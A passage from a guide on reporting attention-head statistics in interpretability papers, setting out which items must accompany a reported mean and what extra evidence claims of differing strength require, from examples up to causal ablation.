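The full version is longer, but most of the extra text can go in an appendix. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but doesn't limit appendices. The interval, standard deviation and baseline should stay next to the mean, where readers will see them.

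### What is essential and what depends on the claim

An item is essential if readers can't work it out from the rest of the report. They can calculate a standard error from a standard deviation and a count, but they can't guess which positions the authors averaged over, whether the mean includes the attention sink or how many heads the authors examined. For any reported mean, the essential items are therefore:

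- the estimand and the aggregation rule
- the sampling unit and the counts at each level
- the spread between units, preferably with a plot
- the meaning of any "±" and the method behind it
- the number of heads or prompt parts examined
- the type of claim

Reporting an interval and a baseline doesn't require a new experiment. A report needs an interval when its claim extends beyond the texts in the study, and a baseline when it describes attention as "strong" or a head as "specialised". Uniform attention is the minimum baseline, but a claim that training produced the pattern needs a stricter comparison, such as a computational null.

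Stronger claims need further evidence:

| Claim | What the report needs in addition |
|---|---|
| The head can produce this pattern | Examples, how the authors chose them, and a check that the mask or the input doesn't create the pattern |
| The head gives the previous token 0.30 of its attention on average in this kind of text | An interval based on independent texts |
| The head's attention is unusually high | A baseline, and either fresh data or a correction for the number of heads |
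| The instruction receives more attention than the document | An interval for the paired difference, and the attention sink's share |
| Models trained in this way develop such a head | Several training seeds, a rule for matching heads between copies, and an interval across seeds |
| The head helps the model copy repeated phrases | The effect of an intervention with its own interval, a comparison with other heads, and the causal assumptions |

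The weak sentence makes the last of these claims but gives evidence only for the second. The full version drops the claim about copying, which is right if the researchers measured only attention. To keep the claim, they would have to ablate or patch the head on texts with repeated phrases and report the effect on the model's predictions. They would also have to state the assumptions that connect this effect to copying, a step that Lin and Liu found missing from many papers.
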